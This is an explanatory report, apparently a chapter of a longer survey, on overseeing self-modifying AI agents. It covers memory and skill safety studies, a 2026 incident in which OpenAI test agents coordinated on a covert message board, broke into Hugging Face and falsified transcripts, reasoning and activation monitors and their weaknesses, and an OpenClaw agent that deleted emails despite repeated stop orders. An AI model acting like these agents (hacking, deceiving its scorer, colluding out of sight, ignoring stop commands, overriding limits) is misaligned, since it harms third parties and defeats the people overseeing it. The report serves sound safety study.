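A supervisor who tested the agent at round 50 would have had no warning of the collapse. The researchers could trace it to a single refund because the agent's record was readable. This would have been much harder if the agent had learned the rule by changing its weights. The run covered one scenario with ten test requests, so it doesn't show how common sudden collapses are.

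The tool experiment had 25 cases, each with two similar tasks. The first was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, for example to unpack an archive. In the second, using the same tool without further precautions could cause harm, for example because someone had tampered with the archive. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. The tool was flawed in 34.5% of all cases, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Inspecting the tools before saving them would therefore have missed nearly half of the failures.

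### The results with newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the 40-case memory test and the tool test. Their report, dated February 2026, was not an independent replication, since it came from the same laboratory and Shao was also one of its authors. But it covered 11 newer models. They also tried adding a safety reminder to the prompt. Averaged over the models, the rates of unsafe responses were:

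| Setting | No memory | With memory | Memory and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The sales figures are weaker evidence of misevolution because nearly half of the responses were already unsafe without memory. In customer service, almost all of the unsafe behaviour appeared only with memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any setting, so the failure is not inevitable. GPT-5.2 was unsafe in all ten customer-service cases, even with the reminder. Each setting had ten cases, so one response changes a model's score by ten points.

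In the tool test, 24–56% of cases ended unsafely, depending on the model. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 40% with or without the reminder, despite its perfect memory results. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a model that uses memories safely will also use tools safely. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the refusal test or the 100-round run.

Self-modification can also make an agent harder to manipulate. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues let agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, spend 48 hours on a social network for AI agents. Some rewrote their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's revised instructions to four models and tested them with 30 attempts at manipulation. The number that succeeded fell for every model, with the largest drop from 16 to 10. But 34 of the 100 most popular posts on the network discussed safety, so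 the agents had unusually good material to learn from. They also stored what they learned in six kinds of places, including logs, code and skill files, so a supervisor who read only the skill files would have missed many of the changes.

Harmful instructions can also outlast the task that produced them. Suppose someone asks an agent to send private settings to an outside address and to save this as the standard set-up. Later, another person asks for the standard set-up, and the agent sends out their settings too. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods. They mixed malicious tasks with ordinary ones, then cleared everything except the skill library and gave the agent three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over into the harmless tasks. The researchers supplied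 the malicious tasks, so the results concern how harm persists, not how often it arises in ordinary use.

Mao and colleagues then added two checks to one of the agents. When the agent saves a skill, a model looks for unsafe passages, and a second component can delete or narrow them but can't add text. When the agent later searches the library, the system ranks each skill by its usefulness minus its risk and retires skills linked to repeated harm. These checks cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. Some of the removed steps were useful, so a second version also tested whether each repaired skill still did its ordinary work. This version reduced harm by 16 percentage points and kept the success rate in the new session within 1.3 points of the unprotected system.

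### Four ways to check a skill before admission

A unit test runs the skill on a chosen input and compares the outcome with the expected one. For "close a project", a test could check that 40 sample files reach the archive intact before the skill deletes the originals. Unit tests work well for scripts because they are repeatable and an error shows where the program failed. They don't cover inputs that nobody tried, such as a folder shared by two projects. They also can't establish that a model will make the necessary safety checks when it uses the script, and missing checks were the problem in many of Shao and colleagues' tool cases.

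Another model can review a skill's written instructions as well as its code. For example, it can point out that "delete the originals" doesn't tell the agent to check the archive first. Such a review takes little enough compute to run on every new skill, and the CoEvoSkills result suggests that it can greatly improve a library. But Badhe and colleagues report that model reviewers can be too agreeable and that they overlook subtle errors and malicious code hidden across several files, so a skill that passes review may still have problems.

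A formal contract states what must be true before and after a skill runs. For example, it might require every deleted file to have an identical copy in the archive. A tool can translate the skill into logical rules and either prove that the skill satisfies the contract or produce a counterexample. As with Reluplex, a proof can cover far more cases than testing, but only for properties that someone wrote down. The translation can also be wrong. According to Badhe and colleagues, no current format verifies a skill's plain-language instructions or its conditions for use before the agent runs it.

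Some developers also use "contract" for a structured document with sections on permissions, evidence and human approval. Liu (2026), in *Contractual Skills*, rewrote eight public skills in this form, and the critical-error rate, as judged by two models, fell from 0.083 to 0.013. But in a separate test, ordinary prose with similar information scored almost as well, so much of the benefit may come from the information rather than the format. Liu stresses that the document can't enforce its own rules, so the software that controls the agent's tools still has to block forbidden actions.

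A human reviewer can ask whether the agent should have the skill at all. For example, the owner may know that a client's contract forbids deleting anything, even if no test or specification mentions it. Review shows whether an informed person accepts the skill's purpose and visible steps. But the reviewer can misread code or trust a harmful step that looks routine, and nobody can carefully read every revision if the agent updates its library after each task.

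### Using verification to decide when to ask a person

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes linking these checks to what the agent may do without asking. The scheme separates actions that the system can undo by itself, such as a file change it holds in temporary storage, from irreversible ones, such as sending an email. Each skill has a list of permitted actions and one of four verification levels:

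| Level | Evidence | Irreversible actions that need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | All |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer vouches that the skill stays within its list | Those outside the list |
| Tested | It also passes trials with agents prompted to act destructively | Those outside the list |
| Formal | A machine-checkable proof shows that it stays within its list | Those outside the list |

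Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration. A digital signature isn't enough to raise a skill's level, because it identifies who endorsed the skill but doesn't establish what the skill does.

Suppose a skill called "close a project" deletes 40 files from a shared drive that the system can't restore, then emails the client. The skill's list of permitted actions includes deletions in the project's folder but doesn't mention email. While the skill is unverified, a person has to approve all 41 actions for each project. Once a reviewer has vouched for the list, the deletions go ahead automatically and only the email needs approval. Over 20 projects, this reduces the number of requests from 820 to 20. People who receive too many requests may approve them without reading. Metere is inconsistent about actions that aren't on the list. In one passage, they go to a person for approval, as in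 this example. In another, they are blocked, so the skill couldn't send the email until someone revised its list.

At the tested level, the system also compares the actions it recorded as approved and completed with the changes it observes in the files. The check passes only if each recorded action matches one observed change to the same target, with no changes left over. If one of the 40 deletions hits another client's folder by mistake, the system observes a deletion it didn't record, and its record includes one that never happened. The system stops the session, but the other client's file is already gone. The check also ignores content, so it still passes if the skill has permission to overwrite a summary and fills it with wrong figures.

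Metere ran 27,000 simulations, some with deliberate faults, and the check caught every fault with no false alarms. This is limited evidence, because the faults were mismatches of exactly the kind that D = S rules out. The simulated system also approved every request automatically, so the experiment doesn't show whether people make better decisions when they receive fewer requests.

The scheme would prevent some of the unnoticed changes that make skill libraries hard to supervise. An agent can't alter a loaded skill during a session without approval, and the changed version must be verified again before the next session. But this slows learning, because if an agent writes ten skills in a day, someone has to verify all ten or keep approving their irreversible actions.

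Verifying a skill also doesn't verify the memories that influence when the agent uses it. Suppose the customer-service agent had a tested skill for paying refunds, with payments on its list. After round 60 it could have issued unjustified refunds through that skill without asking anyone, and the records would have matched the payments.

### When safe skills are unsafe together

Checking skills one at a time can miss dangers that arise only when an agent combines them. Suppose one skill reads private project files and another posts updates to a public website. Each may be acceptable alone, but together they let the agent publish private information.

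*Runaway Reaction* (2026) expresses this in terms of sets. Let G(a) and G(b) contain everything that skills a and b can do separately, and let Q contain everything that is safe. Using the skills together adds a further set, E, of things that neither can do alone. The combination can do everything in

G(a) ∪ G(b) ∪ E.

If all of E lies within Q, each skill is safe on its own. But two skills that are each safe can be unsafe together, because G(a) and G(b) can lie within Q while part of E lies outside it. A reviewer who examines each skill separately never sees E, which in the example includes reading a private file and then publishing it.

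Wang and colleagues examined 1,520 skills from a public registry to find out how common such combinations are. They considered 651 of the skills safe individually, which gives 211,575 possible pairs. An automatic scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs for combining abilities in one of ten risky patterns. After people audited a sample of 200 flags, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of all flags were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). With a further assumption about pairs that match several patterns, about 4% of all pairs would be risky. At that rate, someone who installed 20 of these skills at random would have about eight risky pairs out of 190.

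A risky pair of skills doesn't necessarily cause harm. When Wang and colleagues varied only the installed skills for the same harmful request, the model complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. The skills determined which abilities were available, but the model's willingness to follow the request mattered more. This weakens the claim that combining skills causes harmful behaviour, but not the claim that checking skills separately misses some of what an agent can do.

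Metere's scheme is vulnerable to this problem. Reading files needs no approval because it is not irreversible, and posting to the website needs none if it is on the second skill's list. The agent could therefore publish the private text without asking, and the records would match because the check ignores content. The scheme's confidentiality labels are a partial defence. If the text kept its "private" label when it passed from one skill to the other, the system could refuse to post it. This depends on every file having the right label and on the label surviving when the agent summarises the text.

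Another remedy is to verify the whole installed set. Wang and colleagues' checker does this in under a millisecond per installation, but it recognises only the ten patterns. Even a complete list of risky pairs would not be enough, because the order of the skills and the agent's task also matter. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) points out that two skills can be unrelated in one task and connected in another, for example when the result of a security audit seems to justify a later installation.

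Checking combinations of skills becomes much more work as a library grows. When an agent with 200 skills saves another, the new skill forms 200 pairs and 19,900 groups of three with the existing ones. At the rates in the public registry, the scanner would flag about 45 of the new pairs, and a person would have to review those to find about eight real risks.

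## OpenAI's agents in 2026 and the monitors that read reasoning and activations

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI pursued sub-goals that nobody had set, and some of them broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The habits behind this were in the models' weights, so nobody could edit them line by line, as people can with the skills in a library. But the agents wrote out much of their reasoning in ordinary language as they worked, and OpenAI already had monitors that could read it, though it wasn't running them on these tests.

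### From a test question to a break-in

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use a weakness in software. Each task hides data, called a flag, that the agent has to retrieve to prove it succeeded. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them in isolated virtual computers without the safeguards it applies to customers' models. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The internal model did most of the damage.

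Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The account by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, suggests that a typical agent's sub-goals developed like this:

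1. The agent tries to retrieve the flag by the intended method and fails.
2. It looks for a shortcut. Within hours, agents on the message board had one that worked for every task.
3. It believes that the scorer will also check how it got the flag, so it tries to make the flag look honestly earned.
4. To do that, it wants to know exactly how the scorer works.
5. Hugging Face may hold clues, so it joins the attack.

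OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained the flag. The agents could have stopped at step 2, and their later work did not raise their scores. Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent also kept gathering keys it had no use for, but OpenAI's agents wrote down their reasons for what they pursued.

OpenAI (2026) first reported, on 21 July, that the models had been trying to obtain test solutions. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. A month after the first account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described both motives. The motive affects what a correction has to do, because hiding the answers more carefully would not discourage an agent that already has the answer and is worried about how it looks.

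### A habit learned in training

The message board depended on a learned sub-routine. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents, using a tool for exchanging messages. During training, some agents without this tool left notes in shared storage, often as reminders to themselves. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and started replying. Training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI later found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant over one training run, but more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common.

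The first known request on the board dates from 12 May, when an agent asked whether anyone had a file it needed for its task. By July, agents were using the board to organise work. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

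A spot check could easily have missed this. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, about 4% of them used the board, and someone who read 20 random transcripts would have had a 44% chance of seeing no sign of it. Some agents that found the board recognised the activity as hacking and left, and at least one took steps to stop the transfer of private data. A supervisor who read only those transcripts might have concluded that the model was safe.

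### What staff saw, and when

OpenAI had three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July, and connected its own agents to the attack only on 20 July:

| Date | What people at OpenAI could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response did not know the board existed or why it mattered |
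| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded a shared store of software packages, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took the store offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
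| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began an investigation and started stopping runs |
| 20 July | Credentials found in the investigation matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym |

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders could see both the run and the message board, two weeks before agents first executed commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The alarm worked, and a person then decided to let the run continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

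On 5 July, staff rebuilt the store, which wiped the message board and closed the known routes to administrator control. ExploitGym resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet. The repair had changed the agents' environment, but the habit of looking for a shared channel was still in the weights. OpenAI notes that the agents that rebuilt the board came from a model trained while the first board was available.

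OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was at its height. By 12 July many of the agents' runs had ended, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and activity on the board declined over the next day. Hugging Face's own security team detected and contained the intrusion. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned separate actions against its own network, and OpenAI discovered the rest only in the investigation that followed.

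### Stopping hundreds of agents

No one had a single control that could stop all of this. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six programs the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. They then blocked ExploitGym altogether and cut off network access. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It stopped training and running the model itself on 25 July, but found another version from the same family on 29 July and shut that down too.

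On 19 July, agents built on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. Soares and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2015, in which an agent stops on command but the machines it has programmed keep running. A supervisor who ends a run also has to find the accounts, files and messages that its agents have left for others.

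OpenAI has since worked on faster ways to stop agents. Its technical report describes tools that would halt every run of a given type at once. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

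### The records behind the reconstruction

The investigators could reconstruct most of the incident because the agents had left so much text. Wijk and colleagues worked from the messages and files on the main board and from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. Hugging Face had its own records. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, according to Fortune (2026).

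The volume was also the main obstacle. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to leave most of the reading to AI models, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. They warn that these models were often unreliable and may have made mistakes that nobody caught. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote their further warning that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

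The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy either. The agents expected the scorer to read them, and researched ways to falsify or delete parts of them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs or different kinds of tampering, and neither account makes clear which. Both accounts describe agents that planned the deception openly in their reasoning, so reading the reasoning could expose a false entry in the list of actions.

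OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that even OpenAI's own researchers could not use it during the outside investigation. He also searched the investigators' 91-page report and did not find the words "activation" or "interpretability". Locking the model away was a sensible form of control, but it prevented some useful tests. For example, nobody could rerun an agent after telling it that the scorer ignored its method, to see whether it would stop at step 2.

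### Monitors that read written reasoning

A reasoning model writes a long working text, called a chain of thought, before and between its actions. A reasoning monitor is usually a second language model that reads this text and the agent's actions and estimates whether the agent is doing something it shouldn't.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent edits one of the test files. The edit alone is ambiguous, because the test may have contained a mistake. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning has much better evidence of cheating if the agent has just written that the program is too hard to fix and that it will make the test always pass. The monitor may also detect the cheating earlier, because the agent writes the plan before making the edit.

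Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught more cheating on programming tasks than one that read only its actions. In its summary, OpenAI wrote that advanced reasoning models often state their intentions very clearly, and that a person can't realistically review 10,000 lines of complicated code. Training a model against such a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

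The agents of July 2026 wrote just as openly about what they were doing. One wrote that it had left its original task and "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. Another noted that it was using a leaked credential to attack a third party, which might be outside its intended scope, and then weighed this against its goal of finding a solution. A third hesitated over whether its next step was authorised, but continued when another agent posted "GO" on the board and set a deadline. A supervisor reading along would have seen the intended sub-goal, the new one and the moment when the third agent dropped its objection. Bush and colleagues needed probes and a game played on a grid to see anything comparable in the Sokoban network.

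### How far to trust what a model writes

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that readable reasoning gives developers an opportunity to oversee models, but one they could easily lose. On hard tasks, a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory, since it can't hold every intermediate step in its activations. On easier tasks, it may only tend to write out its reasoning, and that tendency can change. More reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary language, and new designs might let models reason without writing anything. The researchers therefore recommend that developers measure how much a monitor can learn from each model's reasoning, and consider the result when deciding how to train the model and whether to release it.

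Measurements since then have been mixed. Researchers at Anthropic reported one of the discouraging results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints in multiple-choice questions, and both reasoning models they tested mentioned the hint in less than half of the cases where it had changed their answer. But a model hardly needs to reason to copy a hint, so by Korbak and colleagues' argument this is where the text should be least informative. A break-in that takes several days requires much more working memory.

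*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a broader set of tests. Some tests change part of the model's input and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. Monitors that could read the reasoning did considerably better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning had not materially reduced the advantage of reading the reasoning in the training runs they examined, though those runs are now about a year old.

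A monitor can also fail when the reasoning is informative. Hall and Thompson tested several AI models as monitors on transcripts that people had labelled for misbehaviour. At a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides its abilities. Many of the sandbagging cases were artificial, because researchers had told a model to underperform and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning.

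If a company checks 10,000 transcripts at those rates and 100 of them contain sandbagging, the monitor flags 80 of the 100 but also 495 transcripts that contain none, so only about one flag in seven is correct. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are good for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but much less suitable for catching almost every case. Two of Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, unexpectedly refused to review the transcripts at all.

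### What OpenAI monitors now

OpenAI was already reading its agents' reasoning before the incident. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a system that reviewed internal coding sessions after they ended and sent suspicious ones to people. The system covered most internal coding, and OpenAI also monitored many of its largest training runs. The company had not extended this monitoring to the cybersecurity tests, where it had also deliberately removed other safeguards.

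After the incident, OpenAI required reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For models of the more capable Astra class, it requires them whenever the models use tools. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it.

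A one-hour delay would have been short enough in July, but not by a huge margin. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They exchanged an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour, so a discovery could reach many other agents within an hour. In the long term, OpenAI aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases.

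OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system as it stood in late October. It has four automated layers, followed by a human response:

- linear probes on the model's activations
- a model that reviews what the agent has done
- an agent that investigates
- a further automated investigation

Layers make it practical to monitor many sessions. Suppose that 100 of a million sessions are harmful, and each layer after the first examines only what the previous one flagged. If the probes flag 95 of the harmful sessions and 2% of the others, the reviewing model has about 20,000 sessions to read instead of a million. If it then keeps 90% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones, fewer than 300 remain to investigate, about 86 of them harmful. No later layer can recover the five that the probes missed, so the probes need a low threshold, even though this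 gives the reviewing model more sessions to read.

Some evidence suggests that probes can do this. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that when models cheat, their activations contain a clear signal that probes can detect while the model is running. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. As in the sleeper-agent test, such a probe can warn of cheating without identifying the cause.

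OpenAI checks its monitors against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits samples of its current traffic, and lets testers try to defeat the system. Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks testing the version in place on 21 July and found several previously unknown weaknesses (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026).

### Turning activations into text

A probe checks for something people already thought to look for, such as whether the model is cheating. A tool that describes activations in words could reveal a sub-goal nobody had anticipated, including one the agent left out of its written reasoning.

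*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a good example of such a hidden sub-goal. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Before it wrote any of that line, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible last words. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model had chosen its last word before writing the line, and nothing in its output up to that point revealed this.

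The researchers found these representations by breaking the activations into many small components and working out what each one meant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method skips this step. One language model describes the activations in words, a second reconstructs the activations from the description, and training rewards a close match.

The couplet can illustrate this with made-up numbers. Suppose the activations at the end of the first line are just (4, 0, 2), and the first model tries out three descriptions:

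| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "A poem about vegetables" | (1, 0, 2) | 9 |
| "The next line will end in 'rabbit'" | (4, 0, 1) | 1 |
| "The next line will end in 'rabbit', and a child is reading" | (4, 0, 2) | 0 |

Training favours the longer description of the rabbit, even if there is no child. The two models may have come to use "a child is reading" as a code for a 2 in the third position. A supervisor who reads that description learns something true about the next line but is also misinformed about the reader, and can't tell from the text which part is false. An intervention like the one on the rhyme can test the description, but it takes far longer than reading a sentence, so a monitor can't run one for every alarm. Some false details are acceptable, though, if the monitor only has to pick out sessions for a closer look.

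### Outside reviews

Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's monitoring as well as OpenAI's. METR (2026) reported in March on a three-week test of part of Anthropic's internal system. Its tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic then fixed some of them. None of the weaknesses seriously undermined the main claims in the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

According to The Decoder, a METR report of May 2026 used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 cases in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will voluntarily disclose its own cases, and came with six reports. The same month, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*,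 which notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It makes no recommendations, but reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems.

### An optimistic and a sceptical reading

Optimists can argue that monitoring was not switched on in July and so did not fail. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Henry makes the same point against the physicist Barak Shoshany, who had cited the incident as proof that containment and monitoring don't work. The agents stated their intentions in plain language and described their attempts to deceive the scorer. Ordinary safeguards might also have helped. In OpenAI's later tests, the set-up it uses for ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

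Sceptics can answer that OpenAI chose and improved its monitors after learning what the agents had done, so a system that recognises this incident may not recognise the next one. A hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and on a shared message board one agent's discovery was enough to equip the others. An earlier alert might not have stopped them either, since people at OpenAI had already seen the message board twice and let the work continue. The agents also believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and worked hard to falsify them, but they happened to plan this in text that investigators could read. A model that expected a monitor to read that text too might be more careful. The UN panel likewise notes that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

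Both sides accept that a monitor would probably have caught these particular agents, and neither has good evidence about agents that hide their reasoning. They disagree about how soon such agents will appear and whether activation monitors will be reliable by then. Better tests could narrow the disagreement. One would be to run the monitors on incidents that the monitors' developers had never seen, and to measure both the time until the alarm and the time until someone stopped the agent. Another would be to compare an agent's written reasoning with a description of its activations across many ordinary sessions. If the two began to diverge after a round of training, supervisors would have some warning that the written reasoning was becoming less reliable, provided that they could trust the description.

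## People supervising agents: a biology laboratory, an inbox and the law

OpenAI sends its most serious alerts to staff whose job is to respond to them, but most people who supervise an agent do so while using it for a task of their own, such as analysing data or tidying their email. Several studies from 2026 recorded what these people can see, what they approve and how often they miss mistakes.

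### A right answer from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. Passi and Singh followed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The team turns ordinary laboratory jobs, such as computing a statistic or drawing a plot, into tasks that it can repeat with different agents and instructions. Nobody watches the agents continuously, but the team examines the results and logs afterwards and asks whether a scientist would accept the method.

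One task used videos of fruit flies near a small light. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the speeds with the light on and off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent's answer was within the permitted tolerance, so it seemed to have passed. But when the team reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly with a large amount of labelled data to represent the whole group. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

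Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 5, but an agent that measures only the fly with the most data also reports 5 if that fly is the third. Tightening the tolerance would not expose the shortcut, because both answers are the same. A second set of videos would expose it if the fly with the most data were the one that sped up by 9. Similarly, testing a robot's grasp only on white cups could miss a grasp that fails on cups of other colours.

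### What a supervisor needs

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four conditions:

- knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail
- observation of its intermediate steps as well as its results
- control over what it may do, for example by limiting which files it can open
- timely intervention, such as pausing the agent or undoing its work before an error spreads

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. Yet the companies that made the agents Passi and Singh observed concentrated on intervention and, at times, control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

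A supervisor can audit an agent's work afterwards, monitor it during the run or steer it beforehand. The fly team caught the shortcut by auditing, but an audit comes too late to prevent harm, and the records may be too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidents whose birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Even a complete log may not show why an agent chose a tool or dropped a constraint. Asking the agent to explain afterwards is a poor substitute because its explanation can be coherent but wrong.

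Monitoring has the same problem of volume, and the supervisor also has to keep up as the agent's plan changes. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing people a few informative cues instead of a scrolling log. In their example, the agent labels each moment of a fly's walk as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). It calculates the leg's speed, smooths it and applies a cutoff, but only while the fly is walking. Ryo first looks at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they don't, something went wrong before the labelling started.

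This check takes seconds, but it can miss a subtle error. Python numbers items from 0 and MATLAB from 1, so an agent that passes data between the two can shift every label by one frame. The code runs without errors and the legs still alternate on the plot. If stance and swing each lasted ten frames, two frames in every 20 would have the wrong label. The plot illustrates what a good cue might look like. It doesn't show that people could use one in time, because the laboratory doesn't watch its agents live.

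The team debated how much to specify when steering agents. A sparse prompt gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a detailed one also supplied intermediate steps and helper code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. A sparse prompt exposed more of the agent's own assumptions but left more room for bad ones. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run. Ordinary users have a different problem, because by spelling out every step they do much of the work they wanted to delegate.

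The agent must also be unable to change the limits a person sets. When Sakana AI tested an automated research system in 2024, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code.

### An inbox that its owner couldn't protect

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the personal assistant OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

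A screenshot on the programmer Simon Willison's blog shows the times of her messages. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It continued, noting in one command that it would keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended its processes.

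Yue said the agent had lost her instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long job periodically replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. The same request had worked well on a test inbox, but that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the test could not have revealed the problem. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and the summary left out her instruction to wait.

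The agent gave a different account. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. But her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction, so the reply is weak evidence that the instruction was available to it while it was deleting mail.

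Yue knew what the agent was supposed to do, saw that it was doing something else and reacted within minutes, but she lacked control over it. Her original condition and later orders worked only if the agent acted on them, whereas ending the processes did not require its cooperation. The off-switch game examines when an agent would choose to leave its switch working, but if stopping depends on the agent's response, a supervisor can only request it. If Yue had given the agent permission to read mail but not to delete it, it could not have deleted any, even after losing her instruction.

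### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents do things their users haven't authorised. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 real cases from news reports, online forums, research papers and other sources. They turned these into 44 tasks and created another 242 by varying the setting, the pressure on the agent or the consequences of overstepping.

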